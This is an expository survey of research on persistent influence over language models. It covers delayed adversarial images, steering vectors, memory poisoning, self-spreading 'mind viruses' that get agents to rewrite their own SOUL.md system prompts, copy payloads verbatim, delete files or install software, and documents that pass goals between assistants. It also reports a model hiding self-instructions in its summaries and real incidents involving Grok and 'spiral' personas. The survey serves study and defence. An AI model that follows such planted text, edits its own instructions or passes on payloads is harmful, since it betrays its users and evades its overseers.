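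Staying in the context is therefore not enough for an image's effect to last. The image from the simplest search stayed there as long as the others and contributed to the model's activations at every turn, but it had been fitted only to a question asked right after it. Searching over conversations of many lengths seems to help an artifact work at new lengths, much as variety among prompts helps it work on new prompts.

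The tests at 27 turns suggest that the image generalizes to conversations much longer than those used in the search. But running the search for four times as long made the image less successful in the holiday conversation, probably because it had overfitted to the exchanges used to make it.

### Steering at every token

Steering vectors don't weaken as a conversation gets longer. Xenos and colleagues compared several steering methods with the system prompt on Qwen3-8B, using the same 20-turn conversations. The table gives the percentage of replies that met each standard at the start and end of the conversation.

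| Method | Concept present | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive Covariance Steering | 95 → 98 | 98 → 83 | 93 → 80 |
| Linear-AcT | 66 → 59 | 83 → 76 | 52 → 37 |
| Contrastive Activation Addition | 51 → 50 | 65 → 13 | 36 → 10 |
| System prompt | 91 → 71 | 100 → 100 | 91 → 71 |
| No steering | 2 → 2 | 100 → 100 | 2 → 2 |

Contrastive Activation Addition is the standard way to make a steering vector. Linear-AcT transforms activations in many layers instead of adding a vector in one.

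Under the system prompt, the text stayed fluent but the concept gradually disappeared. Under the standard vector, the concept was as common at the end of the conversation as at the beginning, but most of the text had collapsed into repetition. The vector did not weaken, but each steered reply stayed in the context, so both the vector and the earlier steered text influenced later replies.

Contrastive Covariance Steering, the method that Xenos and colleagues propose, tries to remove everything from the vector except the concept. It starts from the difference between the average activation for the target concept, $\mu_t$, and the average over all concepts, $\mu_G$. It then keeps only part of that difference:

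$$v_t = P_t\,(\mu_t - \mu_G), \qquad A_t = S_t - \frac{r}{|N_t|}\sum_{c \in N_t} S_c$$

$S_c$ measures how widely the activations for concept $c$ spread in each direction around the overall average, $N_t$ is the set of other concepts, and $r$ is a weight. $P_t$ keeps the few directions in which $A_t$ is largest, where the target's activations spread much more than those of the other concepts typically do. This mostly excludes directions that many concepts share, such as a common topic or writing style.

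The researchers tested this by choosing examples so that about 90% came from one cluster of topics. A vector made without the projection then pointed largely towards that cluster (cosine similarity 0.85), and its steering score fell by 46%. With the projection, the similarity was 0.07 and the score fell by 12%. An impurity in the vector would do more harm over 20 turns than in one reply, because the software adds the vector at every token and the affected text influences later replies. That may explain why the purer vector lasted longer, but the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. The standard vector produced fluent text only 65% of the time even at the start, so it began closer to failing.

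By the end of the conversations, the advantage over the system prompt, 80% against 71%, is also uncertain. The test used only 30 conversations per method, with five concepts and one model, and a reply passed even if the concept fit awkwardly. In single replies on the same benchmark, where the scoring gave more credit for quality, a prompt beat every steering method. The long conversations show that some steering can last for 20 turns, but not that it will generally outlast a written instruction.

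### Why steering can still fade

The method in *DIAL* also acts at every token, but it adjusts the push to the situation. A small trained network, the adapter, reads an instruction and the 16 most recent states of the model, and from these it computes a direction $u$ and a threshold $\tau$. If the current activation $h$ falls short of the threshold, the adapter moves it up to the line:

$$h' = h + \max\big(0,\; \tau - \langle u, h\rangle\big)\,u$$

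A further step adjusts the length of the result. Activations already past the threshold stay as they are. The same fixed instruction therefore causes a change that varies from token to token. The adapter learned by imitating classifier-free guidance on the same model, so it needed no example answers.

The adapter acts at every token and received the same instruction throughout the ten-turn conversations with Gemma-2-9B, but its effect still faded. Its concept score was 1.55 in the first reply, 1.13 in the second and 0.69 in the tenth. The effect still lasted longer than that of an ordinary instruction in the first message, which had fallen to 0.20 by the tenth reply.

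The adapter had trained only on single replies, with no earlier conversation in the context. *DIAL* describes a second version trained with one to four unrelated turns before half of the requests. The second version's overall score, which combines the concept with fluency and attention to the request, stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 for all ten turns, while the original's had dropped to 0.75 by the tenth. As with the image, longer conversations in training largely prevented the fade.

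Training on longer conversations doesn't always help. In a third method, the researchers used LoRA to train the model to respond to a line naming the concept at the start of the reply. When only the first reply contained the line, the effect was mostly gone by the second. Including earlier conversation in the training context made no difference, and the overall score was still only 0.12 by the tenth turn.

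The likely reason is that the extra turns came before the line. The model learned to follow a line at the start of its current reply, however much text preceded it, but never had to follow one from several replies earlier. In the search for the delayed image, the extra turns came between the image and the question, so the search favored images that still worked after those turns.

### One reminder in a long coding session

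Work with coding agents produces conversations far longer than 27 turns. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses 57 real sessions with two such agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, donated by volunteers. The longest has 2,484 user turns. The study tests whether a model keeps the manner of its trained persona throughout such long sessions. To test the model partway through a session, the researchers copied the session up to that point, asked one unrelated question in the copy and then discarded the copy, so that the question couldn't influence later measurements.

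For comparison, the model answered the same question after meaningless filler of the same length. Another model scored every answer from 0, fully drifted, to 3, fully in the manner of the trained Assistant. When asked for its favourite programming language, one model replied that it had no preferences after filler but chose Python after the coding session.

On one long session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower than they did after filler. All 23 read the same transcript from a Claude model, so for most of them the result partly measures how readily they adopt another model's manner. The average effect over all 57 sessions was much smaller, at 0.165 points for Claude Sonnet 5, and five judging models disagreed about whether it was positive. Differences between models were more consistent. In an extension from September 2026, Claude Opus 5 drifted by 1.2 points and GPT-6 hardly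 drifted.

This drift was already present a tenth of the way through a session and declined slightly afterwards, whereas Llama 2's had built up round by round. Shuffled sessions and sessions on unrelated work had a similar effect, so the model seems to respond more to the kind of text in its context than to the length of the conversation. That would also explain why compaction, in which the software replaces older history with a summary, made almost no difference. Over 169 compactions, the average change in the drift was 0.03 points.

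Ding and colleagues then inserted a single exchange of about 78 tokens that reminded the model it was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences and demonstrated a terse reply to a coding request. They tested Claude Sonnet 5 in ten sessions, both immediately after the exchange and up to 100 of the model's messages later. Answers averaged 2.91 out of 3 with the reminder and 1.54 without it, and the benefit didn't fade over those 100 messages.

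Some of the benefit came from the interruption itself. Exchanges with the same structure about unit conversions, note headings or numbered lists raised the score to around 2. But scores after the reminder were higher than after the unit-conversion exchange, by 0.83 points immediately and 0.99 points later, so the reminder's content also had a lasting effect.

The researchers also inserted a restatement of the session's original goal, and its effect on the score did fade. The score measures whether an answer sounds like the trained Assistant. A coding goal has no bearing on whether a model should claim to have a favourite language, whereas the reminder explicitly denied preferences that several of the test questions asked about. The fading therefore does not show that the model forgot the goal. A different test is needed to find out whether agents keep working towards an assigned goal.

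### What the lasting effects have in common

The delayed image and the reminder in the coding sessions each entered the context once, and both could still change an answer much later. They have an advantage over an instruction to mention islands in every reply because they are relevant to a later question. Attention favours relevant content, so a question about stocks could increase the image's influence after 25 replies in which it had almost no effect.

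When an instruction applies to every reply, each failure to follow it makes the next a little more likely. If the model leaves out islands once, that reply stays in the context as an example of a reply without islands. The chatbots that took up their partner's instructions must have learned from examples of this kind, because they had only the partner's messages to learn from. Early replies that comply can strengthen an effect in the same way, at least until the model starts repeating itself, as it did with the standard steering vector.

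The image can't have relied on such a build-up of visible examples, because in a successful attack none of the earlier replies mentioned the recommendation. The image must have influenced the final answer either directly or through small changes in the activations of later tokens that left the text looking normal. Nobody has separated these two routes. Blocking attention from the final question and its answer to the image, as Ben-Tov and colleagues did with suffixes, would show how much of the effect depends on the direct route.

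The direction of a change may also affect how long it lasts. The reminder called for behavior that Claude's training already favored, so its effect may have lasted more easily than that of an instruction to adopt an unfamiliar habit. Training did not favor the behavior the image was meant to produce, and Schlarmann and Hein had to build persistence into the search.

For the phone-selling chatbot, a delayed recommendation is easier to sustain than a sales strategy, because the recommendation only has to appear once, when the customer asks what to buy, while a strategy would have to shape many very different replies. These experiments scored only a fixed recommendation, a recurring concept or a tone of voice. Even the recommendation would probably be lost if the software replaced the conversation, including the image, with a written summary before the customer asked.

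## Can the effect reach a new conversation after the context is wiped?

A conversation doesn't change the model's weights, so an effect can persist after the context is wiped only if something from that conversation becomes part of a later one's input.

Agents can carry the effect into a new conversation in several ways. Many assistants keep a memory, a store of short statements about the user that the software loads into later conversations. Agents that can use a computer also write files, and the software may load some of these at the start of every session. Agents that work together send each other messages, so one agent's output becomes another's input.

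The effect can also pass through the summary that replaces a conversation when it gets too long, because the model writes that summary. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI security, quotes an OpenAI report about a model in training that was summarizing its own work on a coding task. The model added instructions telling itself to adopt a persona that answers to no company or government. It then resumed the task without mentioning them, a later summary left them out, and OpenAI saw no change in behaviour. Text can apparently reach the next context without the model acting on it.

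### A false memory that waits

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a document could plant a false memory about a user. Suppose a user asks an assistant to read a web page, and text on the page leads it to save a note that the user prefers a certain brand of drink. The note could then influence a conversation about shopping weeks later, when the page is no longer in the assistant's context. Security researchers call this memory poisoning. The attacker controls only the page and never sees the user's memory or the later conversation.

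The attack has to get through three stages, so its overall success rate is a product:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{stored}) \times P(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{stored}) \times P(\text{used} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

The optimized input is a text template with a gap for the false memory the attacker wants to plant. One language model proposed templates and a second explained why they had failed. The search scored templates only on the first stage, storage. Pulipaka and colleagues tried the template on 700 pairs of a document and a false memory. In 500 pairs the memory concerned preferences, beliefs or manner of speaking, and in 200 it concerned actions an agent should take. The table shows results for assistants that decide for themselves what to save. The last column shows how often an agent acted on a memory about actions when the memory was in its context and a later request was on a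 related subject.

| Model | Stored, preferences | Stored, actions | Acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 80% |

The last column covers only cases in which the first two stages succeeded. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, acted on such memories 60% of the time, but it rarely stored them. When the later request was related, all three stages succeeded in 41% to 74% of cases for preferences and 3% to 66% for actions, depending on the model.

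When the later request was unrelated, the combined rate was never above 5%. A separate model chose which memories to load, and it picked the false one at least 90% of the time for related requests but at most 18% of the time for unrelated ones. The delayed image in the previous section also relied on the later conversation being relevant.

The template takes effect once and remains in the document. A plain sentence about the user carries that effect into the next conversation. The sentence also keeps the details that Jumle's steering vectors lost, and the model can reason from it as it can from any other text in the context.

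Pulipaka and colleagues also examined the internals of several open models and found that successful templates had drawn more attention than failed ones. Ben-Tov and colleagues found a similar pattern for suffixes. But attention wasn't sufficient, because one model, GPT-OSS-20B, attended to the template and never stored the memory.

Some memory systems store images as well as text. In *Do Agents Dream of False Memories?*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and Al Faruque (2026) made tiny changes to photographs that a user would share with an assistant, so that the assistant would later recall something other than what the photographs showed. They designed the changes on publicly available image models, so they needed no access to the target model. The attack succeeded 61.6% of the time when the conversation had already described the photograph's real subject and 58.4% when the topic was new.

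In this case the original artifact survives, because the memory software saves the altered photograph and shows it to the model again whenever a question calls for it. But Bouzidi and colleagues optimized each photograph separately for one false recollection, so their result is weak evidence about what a single reusable image could do.

### A team of six coding agents

A planted memory affects one user's assistant, but it could spread further if it also led the assistant to plant copies of it elsewhere. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied such ideas, which change an agent's behaviour in ways that infect other agents.

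The researchers found their mind viruses through a form of evolution. Each began as a system prompt that gave an agent a belief and a drive to spread it. A language model, Kimi K2.5, rewrote the prompts, and the researchers ran each new version four times and scored how far other agents took up the belief. They used the better prompts as the basis for the next round and penalized versions that were too similar to a higher-scoring one. The process usually ran for nine rounds.

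The first test used six agents sharing a coding project. Five had an ordinary system prompt, a queue of coding tasks and a private memory file. The sixth had the evolved prompt and could only send messages. After 30 turns, the software told the other agents it was about to wipe their context and gave them one last turn to save what mattered to them. A language model then read each memory file and scored it from 0 to 3. Only a 3, which meant the file clearly advocated the belief, counted as an infection.

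Papadopoulos and colleagues judged the memory file because reading the transcripts or questioning the agents afterwards gave noisier results. The file is also the part that a later session would read. However, the final turn invited agents to write about whatever had occupied them, so an agent with no lasting interest in whales might well mention them after an hour of messages on the subject. Requiring a perfect score reduces this problem but does not remove it.

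Two of the four beliefs were fairly harmless (concern for whales and for the welfare of AI systems) and two were harmful (the supremacy of AI over people and of one country over others). The harmful ones generally spread less. The belief in AI supremacy spread to agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not to any running on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. The researchers had also tried to evolve harmful prompts directly against Haiku, but every attempt failed. Concern for AI welfare spread on all the models except DeepSeek V3.2, which didn't write it to memory, apparently because it handled the tools badly.

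The spread also depended on which agents could message each other. In the main version, the infected agent could message all five others. In a second version, it could message only one, which could then talk to the rest, and infections fell sharply. The first recipient often adopted the belief but failed to pass it on. The search had scored prompts only on the fully connected team, where most of the spread came directly from the original agent, so it had never selected for beliefs that recipients would pass on.

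The delayed image had likewise failed in long conversations until the search included them.

### A chain of wiped agents

The coding team's session ended once the agents had written their files, so that test couldn't show whether an infection survives a context wipe. Papadopoulos and colleagues therefore built a second test, the virus chain, in which every agent loses its context between meetings.

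Each agent has its own computer with two files. One is a memory file, which starts empty. The other, SOUL.md, holds the agent's character and instructions, and the software copies its contents into the system prompt at the start of every session. The layout comes from OpenClaw, a popular program for running personal agents. Only the first agent starts with the virus in its SOUL.md. It meets a clean agent, they exchange messages for ten turns each, and the software wipes both contexts. If the second agent's files now contain the virus and would prompt it to spread the virus further, that agent meets a clean one, and the process repeats.

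The researchers ran a fixed number of meetings at each hop and shared them out among the agents infected at the hop before. The fraction of meetings that produced an infection estimates $p$, the chance that one meeting passes the virus on. If every infected agent meets $k$ others, it infects $kp$ of them on average, and the virus grows when

$$kp > 1, \quad \text{that is,} \quad k > \frac{1}{p}$$

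The experiment refills each hop from the survivors, so a steady rate shows that the virus remains infectious after ten hops. It doesn't show how often a single line of agents would carry the virus that far. If $p$ is one half, a virus would spread quickly when each carrier meets three others, but it would survive ten meetings along a single line only about once in a thousand tries.

Beliefs evolved on the coding team did poorly here. Papadopoulos and colleagues evolved new ones on chains of two hops, scoring them by how well later agents answered questions designed to bring out the belief. Some of the new beliefs kept their infectiousness and most of their content for ten hops. Many others scored well over two hops but lost their content over longer chains.

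### How a belief changes as agents retell it

The infection rate didn't fall when the content faded. Agents kept writing something down and urging the next agent to do the same, even though what they wrote was no longer the original belief. A virus about American dominance, which told agents that they depended on American technology, became a note about depending on the Linux operating system. A virus about AI rights lost its position on rights, leaving only the practice of choosing to treat the next agent as a real mind and recording that choice.

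There were two causes. Each agent reworded the belief and tended to shift it towards something it found more acceptable. The new text also shared SOUL.md with OpenClaw's default instructions about being helpful, which agents were often reluctant to delete. For example, a late carrier of the AI supremacy belief introduced itself as resourceful and direct, qualities that came from the default file, and offered to write monitoring scripts.

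The evolutionary search itself found a remedy, which was to tell agents to copy the text word for word. Gemini 3 Flash often replaced its whole SOUL.md with the virus. Claude Haiku 4.5 was less likely to do that, so the successful versions for Haiku had agents put the text in extra files and share those exactly. With such instructions, the tenth agent receives largely the same text that the search produced, though each copy still requires an agent to comply.

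Persuasion and copying therefore work together, because a virus that only persuades will keep changing, and an agent has no reason to comply with a bare request for a copy. The evolved texts tended to present copying as a way for an agent to preserve something that would otherwise be lost with its memory.

Many of the evolved prompts also used language about consciousness, resonance and signals, whatever belief they carried. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested whether this language helps prompts spread. Versions rewritten without it spread less well on average, especially the harmful ones, but some still spread well. The same themes were about as common in prompts that Kimi K2.5 wrote without evolution, so they seem to come mainly from what the model associates with spreading ideas.

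### Actions, and where agents write them down

The researchers also evolved viruses that carry an action instead of a belief. The four actions ranged from creating a text file that advertises a cryptocurrency to deleting a user's files and installing unknown software. Actions are easier to judge than beliefs because an agent either performs them or doesn't. Their infection rates also held up better, dipping at the second hop and then staying roughly constant. All four spread on both Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash, but an attempt to evolve a virus that leaked secrets failed completely on Haiku.

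Where an agent saved the virus made a large difference to what happened at its next meeting.

| Where the virus was | Passed it on | Didn't try or failed to convey it | Other agent didn't take it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent's SOUL.md, placed by the researchers | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| SOUL.md, written by the agent | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Another file | 17% | 68% | 14% |

An agent with the virus in its system prompt starts each new conversation with the virus's instructions already in context. If the virus is in another file, the agent has to find it, read it and decide to act on it, which it usually doesn't do. About 88% of infected agents had written the virus into SOUL.md. Weighting the two kinds of infected agent by their shares gives an overall transmission rate close to one half, so each carrier would have to meet more than two other agents for the number of infections to grow.

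An effect that persists through SOUL.md is partly carried by the model and partly re-applied by software. An agent chose to write the text there, but ordinary software then inserts it into every session. Preventing agents from editing their own system prompts would have blocked the most effective route in this experiment.

### Which agents resist

Resistance varied greatly between models, and general ability predicted it poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune to the action viruses. Even the first agent, which started with the virus in its SOUL.md, deleted the virus and warned the agent it met. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, though less so when its SOUL.md was empty. GPT-5.4, which had been immune to AI supremacy on the coding team, was about as susceptible to the action viruses as the much smaller Haiku.

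Agents with an empty SOUL.md were generally easier to infect. Coding tasks protected agents, mostly because infected ones kept working on their project files and didn't spread anything. A fixed personality gave no protection. One agent that spoke as a pirate installed the software, saved the instructions in its SOUL.md and promised, still in character, to pass them to the next agent it met. Agents were more suspicious when the software's text said they were on a social network.

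The most effective defence was a one-paragraph warning about self-spreading ideas. When Papadopoulos and colleagues added it to SOUL.md, infections almost disappeared, and evolving new viruses against warned agents didn't bring the infections back. Some warned agents also persuaded the infected agent to remove the virus from its own file.

A stronger search than the one in *Mind Viruses* might find a way past its warning, at least on some models. In a study of memory poisoning, Pulipaka and colleagues used an automated search to write warnings against saving memories from documents. The best warning cut storage of false preferences on Kimi K2.6 from 95% to 6.2%, but the rate rose back to 64.6% when they optimized the attack template against the warning. On Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rate stayed at zero.

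The chain also made it easier for a virus to spread, because agents started with little to do, were connected to exactly one partner, and could talk for ten turns. When the researchers built a small social network where the virus had to spread through public posts, the same evolutionary method found nothing that spread, partly because unrelated posts diluted it. The virus got through only when they added an ordinary computer virus that overwrote SOUL.md directly, without having to persuade any agent.

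### Documents that pass between private assistants

Most people's assistants never talk to each other, but they read documents that other people's assistants wrote. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (September 2026) measures how far an attack could travel by that route. In its simulations, each person has an assistant with a private memory. People ask their assistants to read, write and edit files for ordinary work or home life, and pass the files on. To spread, the attack has to get from an infected document into one assistant's memory, then into something that assistant writes for an unrelated purpose, then into the memory of whichever assistant reads that.

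The artifact is again a template with a gap for a goal. The researchers optimized a separate template for each model on practice simulations and then froze it. The 36 test simulations used new people, files, tasks and goals. This makes it a stricter test of generality than *Mind Viruses*, where each belief or action had its own evolved text. The goals ranged from preferring a particular soft drink to repeatedly running software of the attacker's choice.

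In the main version, a service run by the attacker restores the template's full text in each new document, so an assistant has to preserve only the goal and a shorter instruction from one document to the next. The table shows average results, each from a single infected document. A fourth hop means the goal passed through a chain of four assistants.

| Model | Trial runs to find the template | Assistants that kept the goal | Kept the goal and the means to spread it | Simulations reaching a fourth hop |
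|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4,002 | 38% | 32% | 24% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 372 | 47% | 37% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 109 | 85% | 73% | 61% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 932 | 98% | 71% | 76% |

Many chains stopped only because the simulation ended. To correct for this, the researchers estimated the chance $\hat p$ that a chain which has reached one hop goes on to the next. If $S(h)$ is the share of simulations that reach hop $h$, a constant chance gives

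$$S(h) = S(1)\,\hat p^{\,h-1}, \qquad h_{1/2} = \frac{\log(1/2)}{\log \hat p}$$

where $h_{1/2}$ is the number of hops over which half of the surviving chains die out. The estimate was 0.71 for GPT-5.6 Luna, so its chains halved every two hops, and 0.84 for Kimi K2.6, which gives four hops. For DeepSeek V4-Pro it was 0.98, and very few chains ended before the simulation did.

The most quoted figures come from three larger simulations, each with 30 assistants, up to 60 time steps and three infected documents at the start. The goal reached 60% to 80% of assistants running on GPT-5.6 Luna, 77% to 97% on Kimi K2.6, and 90% to 100% on the other two models, through chains of up to eight hops. Each simulation was run only once per model, so the results show that the goal can spread this widely but are weak evidence of how often it would.

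An assistant that read an infected document adopted the goal between 69% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. But assistants often left the infection out of what they wrote, so clean assistants didn't encounter it often. Infected documents kept the attack going. In one simulation, a single file kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps and accounted for 22 of the 30 infections. Wiping one assistant's memory would not have stopped this, because the file was still in circulation.

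Dangerous goals spread somewhat less than the usual mixture, as they had in *Mind Viruses*. When every goal involved weakening security, leaking data or falsifying records, the share of assistants that kept the goal fell from 38% to 27% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 98% to 91% for DeepSeek V4-Pro. The researchers also searched for a template for Grok 4.6 but gave up after 571 trial runs because of the cost. They argue that resistance makes an attack more expensive but not impossible, and cite the search on Luna, which made almost no progress for a long time before it succeeded. They didn't try the strongest assistants available.

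### What the assistants can carry alone

The outside service supplies a fresh copy at each step, so the main results can't show how well the assistants themselves preserve the text. *Share-Borne AI Virus* argues that the assistants still do the replicating, since each has to remember the goal, write it into a new document and start the exchange with the service. That is true of the decision to spread, but the service provides most of the fidelity over many hops, and lack of fidelity limited the beliefs in the virus chain.

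A second version of the attack leaves out the service and relies on memory alone. Tested on DeepSeek V4-Flash in 30 of the simulations, it left an average of 21% of assistants with both the goal and the means to spread it, compared with 32% to 73% for the main version. It infected at least one assistant in 38% of runs and reached a second hop in 30%, a third in 12% and a fourth in 5%.

The two versions aren't directly comparable because they ran on different models and the memory-only template came from a much smaller search, in which no proposed change improved on the starting text. The weaker template may therefore explain as much of the gap as the missing service does. Once a memory-only chain had started, its estimated chance of continuing was 0.73, about the same as for GPT-5.6 Luna with the service.

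Assistants that had the whole text of the attack in memory more often left it out of a document than paraphrased it. It was left out of 32% of documents at the first hop and about 65% at the second and third, although only five infected documents remained by the third. In the documents that did carry the attack, the instructions to spread it were word for word intact 72% to 80% of the time. Files built around briefings, as in health care and customer support, carried the attack further than personal ones.

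Omission was also the main failure in the virus chain when an agent had saved the virus outside SOUL.md. In both experiments, getting an agent to store a text was easier than getting it to bring the text up again during unrelated work.

The outside service is also a weak point for the attacker, because blocking connections to unapproved servers would disable the main version. The researchers also tried an ordinary classifier that checks whether an instruction seems to come from someone other than the user. It flagged every infected memory from their main template and wrongly flagged 4 of 24 harmless ones.

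### Copying, retelling and unnoticed transfer

Earlier self-copying attacks depended less on the agents' judgement. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that in several of them, a shared memory system stored incoming text and images exactly, so the software did the copying. One of these was *Agent Smith* (Gu and colleagues, 2024), which used a single image to attack a population of agents. Another attack used an optimized string that made any model that read it repeat it immediately. This fixed output spreads well, but an agent that can only repeat a string can no longer do its work.

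*Prompt Infection* (2024) shows that the effect can depend heavily on how the memory software chooses what to recall. In its simulations, agents chose which memories to recall using a score. A prompt that told agents to copy it and also inflated this score spread through populations of 30 to 50 agents in under a quarter of the available turns. When the prompt didn't inflate the score, the number of infected agents soon dropped to zero.

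Self-copying text has since worked on a commercial product. Willison describes a July 2026 demonstration in which Håkon Måløy hid instructions in a Word document. Microsoft's Copilot could follow them while drafting a new document and copy them into it, making that document a carrier too. *Share-Borne AI Virus* also cites an OpenAI report on prompts that copy themselves into emails and files. According to the report, these prompts emerged during OpenAI's adversarial training and had no effects outside the simulated tools.

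Retelling loses content, but it may also make a bias more influential. *Corrupting Ties* (2026) planted a bias in one member of a group of agents and tracked the group's decisions. When the agents were arranged in a ring, the bias sometimes seemed to influence an agent more if it came through an intermediary than if it came directly. The conjectured explanation is that agents recognize and resist an openly stated bias but miss a paraphrased one. The effect may depend on how plainly the bias is worded.

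In the same experiments, the effect depended on the biased agent's position in the network. Planting the bias in the agent at the centre of a star-shaped network shifted about 27% of the surrounding agents' decisions and 22% of the central agent's own later decisions. Planting it in up to three of the outer agents hardly changed the central agent's final decision.

A third kind of transfer uses text that never states what is being transferred. According to Papadopoulos and colleagues, Weckbecker and colleagues (2026) changed agents' preferences for particular animals through harmless-looking conversations that contained specially selected tokens, without either agent noticing. The idea comes from subliminal learning. For example, one model is told in its system prompt that it loves owls and writes lists of random numbers, and a second model trained on those lists becomes more likely to name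 the owl as its favourite animal.

Training on such lists changes the second model's weights, so the preference lasts through every later conversation without memory or files. But someone has to do the training, and the effect is unreliable. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found that giving the first model its preference through a prompt produced meaningful transfer in only one of the four models tested.

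Transfer through messages doesn't change the weights, so the effect could survive a context wipe only if the selected tokens, or equally effective ones, happened to end up in the agent's notes. A note that summarized the conversation would probably leave them out, and an agent that doesn't know it has acquired a preference has no reason to write it down. But a warning against ideas that try to spread themselves might not help, because the agent would see no idea to refuse.

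## What has been seen outside the laboratory?

A few public chatbots and agents have shown lasting effects like those in the experiments, but these cases are less well documented. Outside a laboratory, nobody holds other conditions constant, and the company that runs the product often has most of the evidence.

### A chatbot fixated on a bridge

The clearest public case began as a demonstration. In May 2024, Anthropic was mapping features inside Claude 3 Sonnet and found one that became active when the model read about the Golden Gate Bridge or saw a picture of it. Anthropic strengthened the feature and let the public talk to the modified model. The model recommended spending $10 on driving across the bridge and paying the toll, and when asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge. In *Golden Gate Claude*, Willison (2024) describes asking for pelican names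 and getting "Golden Gate" as the first suggestion.

The demonstration used steering, without added text or retraining. Anthropic found the feature by studying the model rather than by searching for whatever would make conversations turn to bridges. The software re-applied the change in every conversation, so the fixation ended when Anthropic withdrew the demonstration after 24 hours.

The evidence is good, because Anthropic described the change it had made and anyone could try the model. But it said only that the replies to "most queries" began to mention the bridge. It gave no rate and no figures for long conversations.

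### Edits to Grok's instructions

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users on the social network X under a system prompt that xAI writes. In May 2025 it began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about other things. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes one such response to a question about a baseball player's salary. The behaviour stopped within hours.

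In a statement that VentureBeat printed in full, xAI said that someone had changed the prompt without authorization at about 3:15 a.m. on May 14. The new text directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI didn't publish the wording or say who had written it.

Fortune (2025) reported that at the start of July, xAI told Grok to assume that subjective views in the media are biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it could support them. Within days, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the directive on July 8, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

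xAI later gave a different cause. It said that a software update on the night of July 7 had brought a set of old instructions back into use for 16 hours, as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) relates. xAI's engineers experimented with the instructions and blamed three lines, which Willison (2025) reproduces. The lines told Grok not to worry about offending people, to match the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human. Together, xAI said, they made Grok reinforce whatever a thread already contained, including hate speech. If so, one fixed instruction had very different effects in different threads, depending on what users had written there.

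Outsiders can't check this explanation properly. xAI gave no figures from its experiments, and Willison noticed that the line about offending people doesn't appear in the prompt history xAI had published.

A test by the *New York Times* gives firmer evidence that the prompt shaped Grok's answers. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, reporters asked Grok the same 41 political questions under system prompts xAI had used at different times. By the July 11 version, a few sentences in the prompt had moved answers to more than half the questions to the right, especially on government and the economy. Answers about abortion and discrimination still leaned left. A version for businesses, which ran without these prompts, was much more neutral.

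xAI rewrote these prompts several times that summer, sometimes after Musk had complained about a particular answer. This amounts to a slow search by hand rather than by algorithm. xAI's software re-applied each version in every conversation, and an edit could end the effect as quickly as it had begun.

The name "MechaHitler" outlasted the instructions that xAI blamed for it. In mid-July, xAI reported that Grok 4, when asked for its surname, had searched the web and picked up the name from a viral meme. Willison (2025) quotes the report and xAI's fix, a new instruction not to trust outside sources about Grok's identity. The model had written the name, people had repeated it, and a search tool brought it into new conversations. The name is the only thing in the Grok incident that carried over between conversations, and it did so mostly because people repeated it.

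### Personas that users copied by hand

People played an even larger part in the case of the "spiral" personas. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes chatbot characters that claimed to have awakened, talked about spirals and recursion in mystical language, and encouraged their users to awaken more of them. Adele Lopez, a software engineer, gathered the cases by hand from hundreds of accounts on Reddit and a few other sites. She found almost no cases from before January 2025. They multiplied at the start of April, and the vast majority began with ChatGPT 4o.

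Users shared two types of text. A "seed" is a short prompt meant to bring out such a persona in anyone's chat. A "spore" is a longer record of one persona, which lets a user restore it in a new conversation or on another company's model. On April 10, ChatGPT also gained the ability to remember past chats, and some users said this helped.

Lopez tried a few of the seeds on ChatGPT 5 and found that they produced the right sort of persona about half the time. This estimate is rough, because Lopez gave no count, was the only judge of the results, and didn't compare the seeds with a plain request for a mystical character. Still, it suggests that some of the seeds worked for a new user on a newer model.

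A user who pastes in a seed is re-applying it. But the personas wrote many of these seeds themselves, and often seem to have suggested moving them to another model. This resembles the virus chain in *Mind Viruses*, with a person in place of the messaging software. The model produces a text that can recreate the persona, and the user decides whether to pass it on.

The collection can't show how common any of this was, because it includes only posts from people who chose to share their experience. Someone whose seed failed, or who lost interest after a day, would be missing from it. Lopez also found only a few transcripts, so it is usually unclear whether the user or the model raised the themes first.

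There is also a dispute about whether "parasitic" is the right word. A reader who commented on the essay argued that people who believe a persona is a sentient being in trouble have an ordinary reason to spread its texts. The reader compared Lopez's account to describing Christians as people infected by the Bible while ignoring what they believe. Lopez replied that a parasite is still a parasite even if its host is happy to help. Both may be right, since the reader is explaining why people copy the texts and Lopez is describing what the copying does to those people. But if belief drives the copying, the same texts would not spread among people who don't share it. Gizmodo's *The Cult of the Chatbot Is Rising* reports that Lopez also rejected the label "cult" in an interview, because the AI systems were not coordinating and people were organizing themselves.

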